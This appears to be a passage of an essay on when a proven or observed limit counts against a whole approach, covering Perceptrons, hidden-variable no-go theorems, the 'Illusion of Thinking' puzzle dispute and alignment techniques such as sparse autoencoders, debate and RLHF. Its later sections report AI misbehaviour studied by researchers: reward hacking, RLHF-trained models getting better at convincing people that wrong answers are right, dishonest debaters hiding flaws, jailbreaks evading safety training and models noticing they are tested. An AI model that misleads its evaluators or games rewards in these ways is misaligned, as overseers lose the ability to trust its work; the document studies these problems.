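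Passing information between distant vertices is essential. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) contrasts transformers with graph neural networks in which each vertex exchanges messages only with its neighbours. These graph networks need a number of layers that grows as a power of the graph's size, because information about a distant connection has to travel along the edges. Diameter-limited perceptrons had a similar limitation.

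A transformer can also get past the limit by writing out intermediate steps, but Merrill and Sabharwal show that a logarithmic number of steps is not enough to solve problems outside TC⁰. A transformer that can write any number of steps can simulate any computer program, including the one in *Perceptrons* that follows a figure's boundary.

Training can find solutions that use depth. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to keep track of five objects through a long series of rearrangements, another task that probably lies outside TC⁰. Each doubling of the series' length required about five more layers. Doubling the width of six-layer networks let them handle only about seven more rearrangements. For connectedness itself, *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an ideally trained network that applies the same layers repeatedly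 can run for more rounds to solve harder graphs than its training depth allowed.

Minsky and Papert thought connectedness was serial by nature. If that means the steps must follow one another in a long chain, they were wrong, because the number of parallel rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the graph. The unproved conjecture implies a weaker reading, that no fixed number of rounds is enough for graphs of every size. This might not apply to their pictures, because a picture produces only graphs that lie flat on a grid, which might be easier.

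Minsky and Papert also asked how much parallel hardware it takes to save a given amount of time. For a picture of 100 by 100 squares, Merrill and Sabharwal's design needs 46 layers and a trillion blank positions to tell whether a path links two squares. Their 1969 program takes tens of thousands of steps to check a whole figure, but it stores only 28 bits.

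## When does a limit on one version count against the whole approach?

The theorems in *Perceptrons* still hold, but they never ruled out neural networks in general, because networks could drop the restrictions the proofs depended on. Asking five questions would have shown this in 1969, and anyone can ask them about another limit, whether it was proved or found by experiment.

| Question | Answer for *Perceptrons* |
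|---|---|
| Which assumption carries the argument? | Each feature depends on a limited number of points, and one weighted sum gives the answer |
| Could the approach give up that assumption and remain the same approach? | Yes, since Rosenblatt's family of perceptrons already included machines with more layers |
| Is it a representation limit or a training limit? | The theorems prove a representation limit, but the obstacle for multilayer networks was training |
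| Does a known variant escape? | Multilayer networks could represent parity and connectedness, but nobody had a general way to train them |
| Is the wider claim a theorem or a judgment? | A judgment, which Minsky and Papert called an intuition |

Not all the answers favour neural networks. A theoretical way around a limit counts for less than one that somebody has made work. Two theorems from physics show how much the answers can vary.

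### Von Neumann's proof

Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and particles, usually predicts only how likely each result of a measurement is. For example, measuring an electron's spin along any direction always gives +½ or −½ in the standard units, and in most cases the theory gives only the chance of each. Albert Einstein and others suspected that this description was incomplete and that further facts about each electron, called hidden variables, settle the result. They had a good precedent in the theory of gases, where probabilities only reflect our ignorance of how the individual molecules move.

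In a 1932 book on the mathematics of quantum mechanics, John von Neumann argued that nobody could add hidden variables to the theory. His argument uses the expected value of a quantity, which is its average over many measurements on systems prepared in the same way. He assumed that the expected value of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their expected values, even if no experiment can measure both at once. Hidden variables are meant to provide states that give every quantity a definite value, but from this assumption and three others, von Neumann proved that no such state can exist.

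The physicist John Bell later used spin to show what is wrong with this, in *On the Impossible Pilot Wave* (Bell, 1982). In quantum mechanics, the quantity for an electron's spin along north-east is the sum of the quantities for east and north, divided by √2. Suppose a physicist prepares many electrons so that a measurement along east always gives +½. The average along north is then 0, and the average along north-east is about 0.354, which is (½ + 0)/√2, so the averages are additive.

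Individual spin results cannot be additive. If hidden variables fix the result for each electron in every direction, the results along two perpendicular directions and the diagonal between them are each +½ or −½. Additivity would require the diagonal result to equal the sum of the other two divided by √2, but (±½ ± ½)/√2 is either 0 or about ±0.707. For an electron with fixed hidden variables, the expected value is the one result it will give, so von Neumann excluded hidden variables from the start by requiring expected values to be additive there too.

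A hidden-variable theory only has to get the averages right. In a toy theory, each of these electrons could carry a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The result along east is always +½. The result along north is +½ if the number is below 0.5 and −½ otherwise, and the result along north-east is +½ if the number is below about 0.854 and −½ otherwise. The averages are then 0.5, 0 and 0.354, as in quantum mechanics. An electron with the number 0.7 gives +½, −½ and +½, although additivity would require the last result to be 0. According to *The Depth and Breadth of John Bell's Physics*, Bell constructed a family of such models for a single particle's spin.

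### Thirty years of a misread proof

In 1935 the philosopher Grete Hermann found the weak point in von Neumann's proof, its assumption that expected values are additive. *Homer nodded* (Mermin and Schack, 2018) translates her remark that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption". She agreed that additivity holds for ordinary quantum states, because it follows from the theory's formula for averages. But if some undiscovered feature picks out a subset of the electrons, the formula no longer guarantees additivity within that subset. Assuming it anyway means assuming that no such feature exists, which is what von Neumann was trying to prove. Hermann added that the success of the theory's mathematics so far was no reason to expect undiscovered laws to have the same structure.

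Her criticism had little effect. *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944–45 debate* (2026) reports that the search for hidden-variable models almost disappeared for more than a decade, partly because of von Neumann's proof and his authority. Bell could not read von Neumann's book as a student because it existed only in German, but he read about the proof in a book by the physicist Max Born, was discouraged, and turned to more practical work.

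Then in 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that worked. In it, every particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion. Chance enters only through the particles' starting positions. If these follow the distribution given by quantum mechanics, the results of all later measurements also match quantum mechanics. "I saw the impossible done," Bell wrote. The French physicist Louis de Broglie had proposed the essential idea in 1927, so in 1932 people could already have checked whether the proof ruled it out.

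Bohm's theory escapes von Neumann's proof because, in a spin measurement, a magnet pushes the electron in a direction that depends on where the electron started and how the magnet is set up. The measurement does not simply reveal a property the electron already had. Measuring along three directions takes three different experiments, and there is no reason their results should be additive. Bohm explained this in slightly different terms in an October 1951 letter to the physicist Wolfgang Pauli, which *Historical Debates over the Physical Reality of the Wave Function* (2026) quotes. He wrote that von Neumann had tacitly placed the hidden variables only in the observed system, whereas his own theory also placed them in the measuring apparatus. He added that von Neumann seemed to accept that the theory was consistent.

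In 1963, despite a working counterexample, the physicists Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron still described von Neumann's proof as a "rather decisive answer". In 1966 Bell published the same objection as Hermann, whose work he did not know. He also examined a more plausible assumption, that additivity holds for quantities that one experiment can measure together. This assumption also rules out hidden variables for most systems, but only if the result for one quantity never depends on which others are measured with it. Bell saw no reason to accept that condition, because changing the other measurements changes the experiment. Hidden-variable theories could do without it as easily as they could do without von Neumann's assumption, and Bohm's theory already did.

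This was the disputed proof from which Trevor Pinch drew his distinction between the research-area and official-history modes.

### Did von Neumann claim too much?

Several recent writers think that Bell and his followers treated von Neumann unfairly. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, argues that Bell misconstrued the claim. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, points out that von Neumann wrote only that hidden variables were impossible "without changing the present theory in essential respects". On this reading, he ruled out only hidden-variable theories that keep a basic rule of quantum mechanics, which assigns every physical quantity an operator, a mathematical object that determines the quantity's possible results and their averages. Bohm's theory breaks this rule, so it is consistent with von Neumann's conclusion.

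Bub and Dieks also defend additivity itself. If no experiment can measure two quantities together, their sum has no obvious meaning. They think von Neumann was defining it as the quantity whose average is the sum of the two averages, and a definition cannot be false. Mermin and Schack reply that his other assumptions already define the sum, through the operators, so additivity is a further claim that he had to justify. The spin example supports them. A physicist can measure spin along north-east by turning the magnet that way, so it has a meaning of its own, and whether the result fits the other two is a question of fact.

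Von Neumann's summary is also harder to defend than his more careful sentences. In it, he wrote that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" before anything but a statistical description was possible. Golub and Lamoreaux (2024), in *Hidden Variables*, want to rehabilitate his analysis, but they admit that Bohm's theory may be a counterexample to this claim, since it makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics. They suggest that a mistranslation encouraged the misreading, because the English edition has "prove" where von Neumann wrote *prüfen* ("examine"). But that edition came out in 1955, so it cannot explain what happened in the two decades before.

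In 1949, Born wrote that a future deterministic theory could not be a modification of the present one "but must be essentially different", which is close to what von Neumann's defenders now say von Neumann meant. Bell read this careful statement and still dropped the subject. Besides accurate wording, then, readers need to know which assumption they would have to give up. Born told them only that the postulates were "very plausible".

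### A theorem that reaches a whole class

Bell's own theorem, published in 1964, shows what it takes to rule out a whole class of theories. It is easiest to follow in a version that four other physicists published in 1969. A source sends pairs of particles to two distant laboratories, one particle to each. Each laboratory chooses one of two settings for its detector and records a result of +1 or −1. The key assumption, called locality, is that what happens in one laboratory cannot influence the result in the other. Any correlation between the results must therefore come from something the particles carried from the source.

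For one pair of particles, let *A* and *A*′ be the results the first laboratory would get with its two settings, and *B* and *B*′ the results the second would get. Because of locality, *A* is the same whichever setting the second laboratory chooses. The sum *AB* + *AB*′ + *A*′*B* − *A*′*B*′ equals *A*(*B* + *B*′) + *A*′(*B* − *B*′). Since *B* and *B*′ are each 1 or −1, one of the brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The sum is therefore always 2 or −2, so its average over many pairs cannot be more than 2.

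For suitable particles and detector angles, quantum mechanics predicts an average of 2√2, or about 2.83. Almost all experiments since the 1970s have agreed with quantum mechanics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004, revised 2024), experiments in 2015 closed the two main loopholes in the earlier tests.

The derivation of Bell's theorem places no restriction on what the particles carry. It could be a list of numbers, a wave or something nobody has thought of yet, and the limit of 2 holds even if what they carry fixes only the probabilities of the results. The proof relies on locality, which every local hidden-variable theory assumes by definition. A cleverer version of such a theory therefore cannot exceed the limit, which is why this theorem counts against the whole class when von Neumann's did not.

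Bell's theorem does not count against every hidden-variable theory, though people often say it does. In Bohm's theory, the setting of one detector can affect a distant particle, so the theorem does not apply. *On the polemic assessment of what Bell did* (2025) quotes Bell's careful conclusion from 1971 that no hidden-variable theory "which is local in the way described" can reproduce the quantum result. The proof also needs assumptions that most people would hardly notice. One is that each measurement has a single result, which supporters of the many-worlds interpretation deny. Another is that the laboratories' choices of setting are independent of what the particles carry.

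Whether locality was essential depends on why someone wanted hidden variables. Einstein wanted them partly to avoid influences between distant particles, and the theorem rules that out. But it does not stop Bohm's theory from giving particles definite positions and removing chance from their motion. More generally, *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) describes an impossibility theorem in physics as a contradiction between a goal and a set of assumptions. The theorem does not show which of them to abandon, and people with different motives for pursuing the goal may reasonably choose differently. So one has to decide what an approach is for before asking whether it could survive without an assumption.

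Dardashti's main example also shows how the questions can mislead. Physicists in the 1960s wanted to unite two kinds of symmetry. One concerns space and time, such as the fact that rotating an experiment does not change its result. The other exchanges one type of particle for another, such as a proton for a neutron. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the two could coexist but not mix, and most work on uniting them stopped.

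Coleman and Mandula listed five conditions, but they also assumed, without listing it, that the symmetries form a Lie algebra, the usual mathematical structure for describing them. In the early 1970s three groups used a more general structure, which mathematicians had introduced in the 1950s, and found a way to mix the two kinds of symmetry, now known as supersymmetry. None of the groups had set out to get round the theorem. Whether or not nature is supersymmetric, their work showed that the proof of impossibility depended on an assumption nobody was checking. A researcher who examines only the stated assumptions can therefore conclude too soon that an approach cannot work. Dardashti calls such theorems, at least when they are new, "unreliable tools in stopping research programmes".

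### An accuracy collapse without a theorem

Most claims about the limits of current AI rest on experiments, so one can ask which conditions of the experiment the conclusion depends on. For example, in the widely discussed paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

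The experiment used four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two involved swapping two groups of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked each one. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and the main models could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

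On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Reasoning models did better than ordinary language models on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds failed on large ones. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

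Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he wrote largely with the AI model Claude Opus, found two serious faults in the original experiment. The first was that some of the puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) shows that River Crossing with a boat for *k* people is solvable only if *k* is at least 4 or there are at most 2*k* − 1 pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had used a boat for three with six or more pairs, so the models scored zero on puzzles that could not be solved.

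The other fault was that some of the puzzles required answers longer than the models could write. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to leave out Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The collapse remained, because it had already begun at seven or eight disks and at three pairs. Lawsen had acknowledged that it came well before the token limit. He suggested that the models were cutting their answers short because they predicted that the full answers would be too long. This may explain some failures, but not wrong moves early in an answer.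 The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, and the first mistake typically came around move 40.

Random mistakes at a constant rate do not explain the pattern either. A model that made one mistake in every 40 moves, regardless of the puzzle's size, would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but the actual success rate was nearly 100%. The larger puzzle must have made each move less reliable. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025) tested the Tower of Hanoi again with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached that limit, so it was not the main problem there.

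The models' failure was therefore real, but narrower than the paper's title suggests. It depended on requiring a model to write out every step itself. Lawsen's program avoids that requirement. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is poor evidence of reasoning. They compare it to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam. The objection is fair if the aim is to test whether a model can follow a long procedure unaided. But if the aim is to find out what AI systems can solve, there is no reason to forbid programs, just as Bohm had no reason to insist on locality.

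The experiment measured how well a few models from early 2025 had learned to carry out the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi. It did not establish a representation limit. Merrill and Sabharwal's result implies that a transformer can carry out this algorithm if it writes out enough steps. The wider claim about barriers was a judgment, which Shojaee and colleagues worded cautiously. They also acknowledged that their puzzles covered only "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

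The results of later models count heavily against that judgment. In October 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Finding such a proof takes much more general reasoning than moving disks between pegs. Such a proof does not show that the same models could write out a thousand moves without a mistake. The trouble transformers have learning parity also shows that a narrow weakness can persist while the approach succeeds at far more important things.

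### Approaches that nobody revived

A strong objection to drawing any lessons from *Perceptrons* is that people remember the book as a cautionary tale only because neural networks recovered. If they had not, it would now be a respected but minor work on pattern recognition, and few people would ask whether its readers had concluded too much. People rarely write about cases where researchers were right to abandon an approach because of a limit on one version, so the cases we remember are a biased sample.

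Dardashti's appeal to history has the same weakness. He lists four impossibility theorems that physicists found ways around, including von Neumann's and the one by Coleman and Mandula, and remarks that one could infer from such cases that physicists will get around current theorems too. But a list of theorems that failed to stop an approach doesn't show how many others stopped one for good reason. The blog post *no go theorems* (2013) mentions two limits that have stood. Relativity rules out communication faster than light, and thermodynamics rules out perpetual-motion machines, so inventors were right to give up trying to build them.

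The famous comebacks reveal little about how often it is a mistake to reject a whole approach because of a limit on one version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have abandoned 100 approaches for this reason and five later made a celebrated comeback. If the other 95 were hopeless, rejecting the whole approach was a mistake 5% of the time. If 45 of them would have worked had somebody persisted, it was a mistake half the time, even though the celebrated cases are the same five.

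The bias can therefore run in both directions. Memorable recoveries make the inference look less reliable than it is, but mistakes that nobody corrected have the opposite effect. Without money or researchers, an approach has little chance of being shown to work, and neural networks nearly reached that point in the 1970s. So we cannot estimate, even roughly, how often such inferences fail from the story of *Perceptrons*. Somebody would have to list limits as researchers published them, before anyone knew the outcome, and then track what happened to each approach. Even that would work only if some people kept trying the approaches that most had abandoned.

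A single case can still show that an inference can fail, and at which step. The five questions test whether an argument supports its conclusion, so they do not depend on how often such inferences fail. But they come from a case in which the approach survived, so they might be so lenient that any limit could be excused.

Perpetual motion is a useful check on these questions. The argument against it assumes the conservation of energy, which an inventor could reject but which has enormous experimental support. Von Neumann had no evidence that additivity held for individual electrons. No known variant of the machine avoids the argument, and the wider claim follows directly from the law. By these questions, then, the argument counts against perpetual motion as a whole, and the same is true of the case against local hidden variables.

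These questions are least helpful when the limit is real and a way around it is conceivable, but nobody has made one work. Neural networks were in roughly that position in 1969. In such cases, the answers show that the limit has not refuted the approach, but they give no reason to expect it to succeed. A funder with ten such approaches and money for two has to drop eight, and most of those may deserve to be dropped.

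## What does the case teach about judging alignment techniques?

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system do what people intend, or for checking whether it does. When a technique fails a test, researchers must decide whether to repair it or give up the approach behind it, much as funders had to decide about neural networks in 1969. Researchers must also decide whether anyone should depend on the technique in the meantime, a question that hardly arose for perceptrons.

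### Sparse autoencoders

At any point inside a language model, its activity is a long list of numbers. When researchers tried to interpret these numbers one at a time, they often found that a single number responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in each neuron.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to separate the concepts. It converts the list into a much longer one in which only a few entries, called latents, are active at a time, and then rebuilds the original list from those entries. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the number of active latents. Researchers hoped each latent would stand for one concept a person could recognise.

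Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE has found them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that they had instead tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting prompts from users who wanted something harmful, even if a jailbreak (a text designed to get round a model's safety training) disguised the request. They used SAEs that DeepMind had trained on Gemma 2, a model with nine billion parameters.

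The competitor was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activity and learns the weights from labelled examples. It works much like a perceptron's output unit, except that its features are graded and come from a deep network that has already learned them. Both kinds of detector were trained on 4,046 prompts. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

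The linear probe scored 0.999 on this test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that used a single latent could not even fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, a detector did well on new prompts of a familiar kind but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a detector with few latents would pick out the important concepts and ignore accidental patterns in the training data. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt version of the activity, and its score on the unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048. So the SAE had lost some of the information the task required.

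Smith and colleagues gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority, but they did not call SAEs useless. They described their own result as too weak to justify the change without similar failures reported by other groups. They also wrote that "it's extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues". Both kinds of issue could explain their result. The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate one, and that would be a problem for the approach. Or the model may have such a concept that the SAE missed, in which case better training might help.

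The comparison is also a less direct test of the approach than it first appears. After seeing the results, Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. The SAEs also helped the team find a problem in the training data. One latent responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Without that discovery, the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks.

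Other groups found the same weakness on more tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, matched the apparent successes of SAEs with simpler methods, including at finding faults in a dataset. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say promising results misled them several times, until they compared SAEs with a stronger method. They conclude there is little evidence that SAEs are useful "in their current form", but they don't rule out other uses. Because nobody knows a real model's true features, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data with known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of them. That is a bad result for the method, though real models may not store concepts the way the artificial data did.

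Meanwhile, people kept using and changing SAEs. Smith and colleagues welcomed a variant called the Matryoshka SAE, which reduced feature absorption, a fault in which a latent for a specific case stops a more general latent from responding to it. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* called SAEs "a valuable tool" and presented another variant, which averages activity over a whole turn of a conversation.

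How much the DeepMind result counts against "the approach" depends on how broadly we define it. SAEs are one way to split a network's activity into features, which is one way to find out what the network is doing internally. The experiment counts against SAEs for this job, but it supports the broader idea of monitoring a model's internal activity, because the linear probe also uses that activity, and it did almost perfectly with little compute.

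### Was the problem real?

The premise behind SAEs may also be a conclusion that spread too far. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field gave up on reading neurons directly because of misleading evidence from one image model, InceptionV1. He helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread that circuit, and he knows of no other published example.

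When he first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to him. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, at least 99% of them are easy to interpret. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function and only 2–4% remain unexplained, counting positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

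If Cammarata is right, researchers mistook a limit of an old architecture and weak tools for a fact about neural networks, and built SAEs to solve a problem that mostly didn't exist. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. He also concedes that, at weaker activations, a neuron responds to more related things. But his case is a warning that a mistaken verdict can be hard to see from inside a field, since researchers stopped reading individual neurons without anyone needing to attack the practice.

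Both big interpretability teams have since moved towards more practical work. In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving problems directly and measuring its progress. Neel Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that one of his influences was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew it was being tested. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, away from a full account of a network's mechanisms and towards work that could help with safety within 18 months.

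Most of the reasons the update gives for these moves are about urgency. Anthropic needs to investigate misbehaviour by its current models, and the models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey also says that a complete account has proved difficult, but the moves don't show that nobody can fully understand a neural network, because a team can have good reasons to leave a line of research without having shown that it fails.

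### Debate between AI systems

Debate is a technique for supervising an AI system on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One AI system gives an answer, a second looks for a flaw, and they argue until the dispute comes down to a point a person can check. For example, if the first system has written a complicated program, the dispute may come down to whether a particular version of a software library is installed, which a person can check without understanding the whole program.

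Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an alignment method in 2018 and proved that a judge with limited computing power could use it to decide very hard problems. But their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests with human judges and debaters. They fixed several problems by changing the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often make an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They wrote that they had no fix and that the problem might be "an important quantitative limitation" for debate and for a related technique, iterated amplification.

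For example, suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and the dishonest debater says that it is prime. A quick test can show both debaters that this is false. But the dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To win, the honest debater has to choose a range that does contain one, then the right part of that range, and so on. This amounts to finding a factor, which no known method can do in a reasonable time for numbers that large, so neither debater can locate the flaw, even though both know there is one.

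In the terms used for perceptrons, this is closer to a training limit than a representation limit, because a winning argument exists but a debater with realistic computing power can't find it. The original theorem was true but gave little assurance about debates between real systems, much as Rosenblatt's convergence theorem was true but of little use for parity.

### Changing the rules of debate

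*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removed the requirement that the honest debater find the flaw. In its protocol, a prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on that subclaim until they reach a question for a human judge. Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she has the direction right.

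Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, his error is at most 0.01. Under the original rules, Bob would have had to choose the false subclaim and would have lost nine times out of ten. Under the new rules, Alice gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find either.

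Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who, with a limited amount of extra computation, limits how much she gains on average by lying. This holds for any kind of argument. But an honest Alice is sure of winning only if she can answer every question her argument raises and the argument is stable.

An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. Overturning the majority takes errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 for this argument. In an argument with ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance for the conclusion. If Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true.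 This may make the protocol less useful, but it doesn't make it accept false claims.

The protocol saves effort, compared with checking the whole argument, when ρ is much smaller than *q*, the number of subclaims at each step. But increasing *q* also raises the theorem's upper bound on Bob's computation, which includes the factor *q* · 2^(3*q*). This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 2 × 10¹⁹ for 20. A real Bob may need much less computation than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

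The theorem also assumes that the human judge answers the final questions correctly, and it shows that a good Bob exists, but not that ordinary training would produce him. Three of the authors later found and corrected an error in an early version's definition of stability.

The obfuscated arguments problem was a limit on one set of debate rules. Barnes and Christiano were right to say only that it might be an important limitation, since new rules have removed it for some arguments, at least in theory. But it would also be wrong to say that debate now works. Multilayer networks could in theory represent parity in 1969, but this didn't matter in practice until there was a usable way to train them.

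### Learning from human feedback

Most developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers. The developer trains a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, then trains the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, reviews existing research on the method's problems instead of testing one version of it. The paper sorts the problems into two kinds. Better methods within RLHF could deal with the tractable problems, such as careless mistakes by the people who compare answers. The fundamental problems require something besides RLHF. These include people's inability to judge very difficult work, the fact that one reward model cannot represent people who disagree, and reward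 hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing what people wanted.

A division like this would have helped readers of *Perceptrons*. But it rests on judgment, and Casper and colleagues recognised this by calling the line between the two kinds soft. It also depends on how much someone can change RLHF before it counts as a different technique. Readers of *Perceptrons* had the same problem with the word "perceptron", which Rosenblatt used more broadly than the book did.

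If 60% of people want short answers and 40% want long ones, a single reward model will favour short answers for everyone. In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a single reward model has a limit of this kind. They then learned several reward models, one for each group with similar preferences, and trained the language model to do as well as possible for the group it served worst. Their method still learns from human feedback, so the limit does not extend to that whole approach, although somebody still has to decide how to weigh the groups against each other.

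The evidence is stronger for the problem of judging difficult work. Also in 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models with a standard form of RLHF and gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but they were better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming problems.

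People with more than a few minutes, or with better tools, would presumably have caught more errors. Debate is meant to be such a tool. If a debate helps the judge and the judge's verdicts train the model, the result can be called either an improved version of RLHF or the outside help that Casper and colleagues said RLHF needed. The label doesn't affect whether the method works, but people who call it outside help will say that the limit on RLHF was fundamental, rather than one that RLHF overcame.

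Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues turn several of these complaints into a formal trilemma in *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*. They argue that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse human values closely, resist attacks and changes of circumstance, and keep the data and computation it needs from growing faster than some power of the problem's size.

In this result, representation and robustness are matters of degree, with numbers for how closely a system represents people and how well it resists attack. So it counts against any promise to meet the highest standard on everything. We learn much less from it about a system with a narrow purpose, such as helping programmers, because the users may have few important disagreements. For such a system, it is more useful to know how bad the trade-off is at the standards its users need.

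### A barrier to agreement

Some limits are claimed to apply to every alignment technique. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asked how long people and capable AI systems would take to agree about what matters, even if all were perfectly rational. In the published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) describes the results as "rigorous limits to alignment itself, not merely to particular methods".

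This model has *N* agents, some human and some AI, and *M* objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each agent starts with its own beliefs, and they exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates for every objective are within a small distance ε of one another. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to *MN*² log(1/ε), no matter how clever they are or how they communicate.

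For moderate numbers, this is not much communication. Leaving out the unknown constant, 1,000 objectives and 100 agents with ε at 0.01 would take about 66 million bits, or about eight megabytes, which a computer can send in about a second. It would be a burden for people, since each agent would have to give about 660,000 yes-or-no answers if they shared the work equally, but it is hardly an intrinsic barrier to alignment.

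The resources required become prohibitive if the number of objectives is enormous. Nayebi's example is a separate objective for every possible state of the world. A world described by 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million possible states, and one described by 300 has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nayebi therefore concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable.

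A second bound grows with the number of states even when there are few objectives, but it requires more conditions. The agents must reach agreement by first constructing a shared set of starting beliefs in a particular way, the pattern of what each agent knows must have a special structure, and no single bit of a message may change anyone's beliefs too much. Nayebi considers these conditions natural, but they restrict the method, so this bound, unlike the first, does not cover every technique.

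Both bounds also describe the worst case. Some objectives and starting beliefs are this hard to agree on, but most real ones could still be much easier. People's values overlap a great deal, and a language model is trained on a huge amount of text about them before anyone starts to correct it. The model still needs information about those values, but existing text is a far easier source than new judgments.

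Nayebi also describes reward hacking as "globally inevitable", because tests based on random samples will miss rare situations. If two agents' beliefs differ only about a one-in-a-billion event, they will need on the order of a billion samples to notice. This is a serious problem for random testing, but it does not apply in the same way when testers deliberately look for dangerous situations, as Nayebi recommends.

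For two agents with limited computing power, a single objective and loose standards of agreement, Nayebi calculates that one particular procedure could take up to around 10 to the power of 10¹³ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. Because this is an upper bound, it shows how weak the guarantee for that procedure is, but it doesn't rule out a faster procedure.

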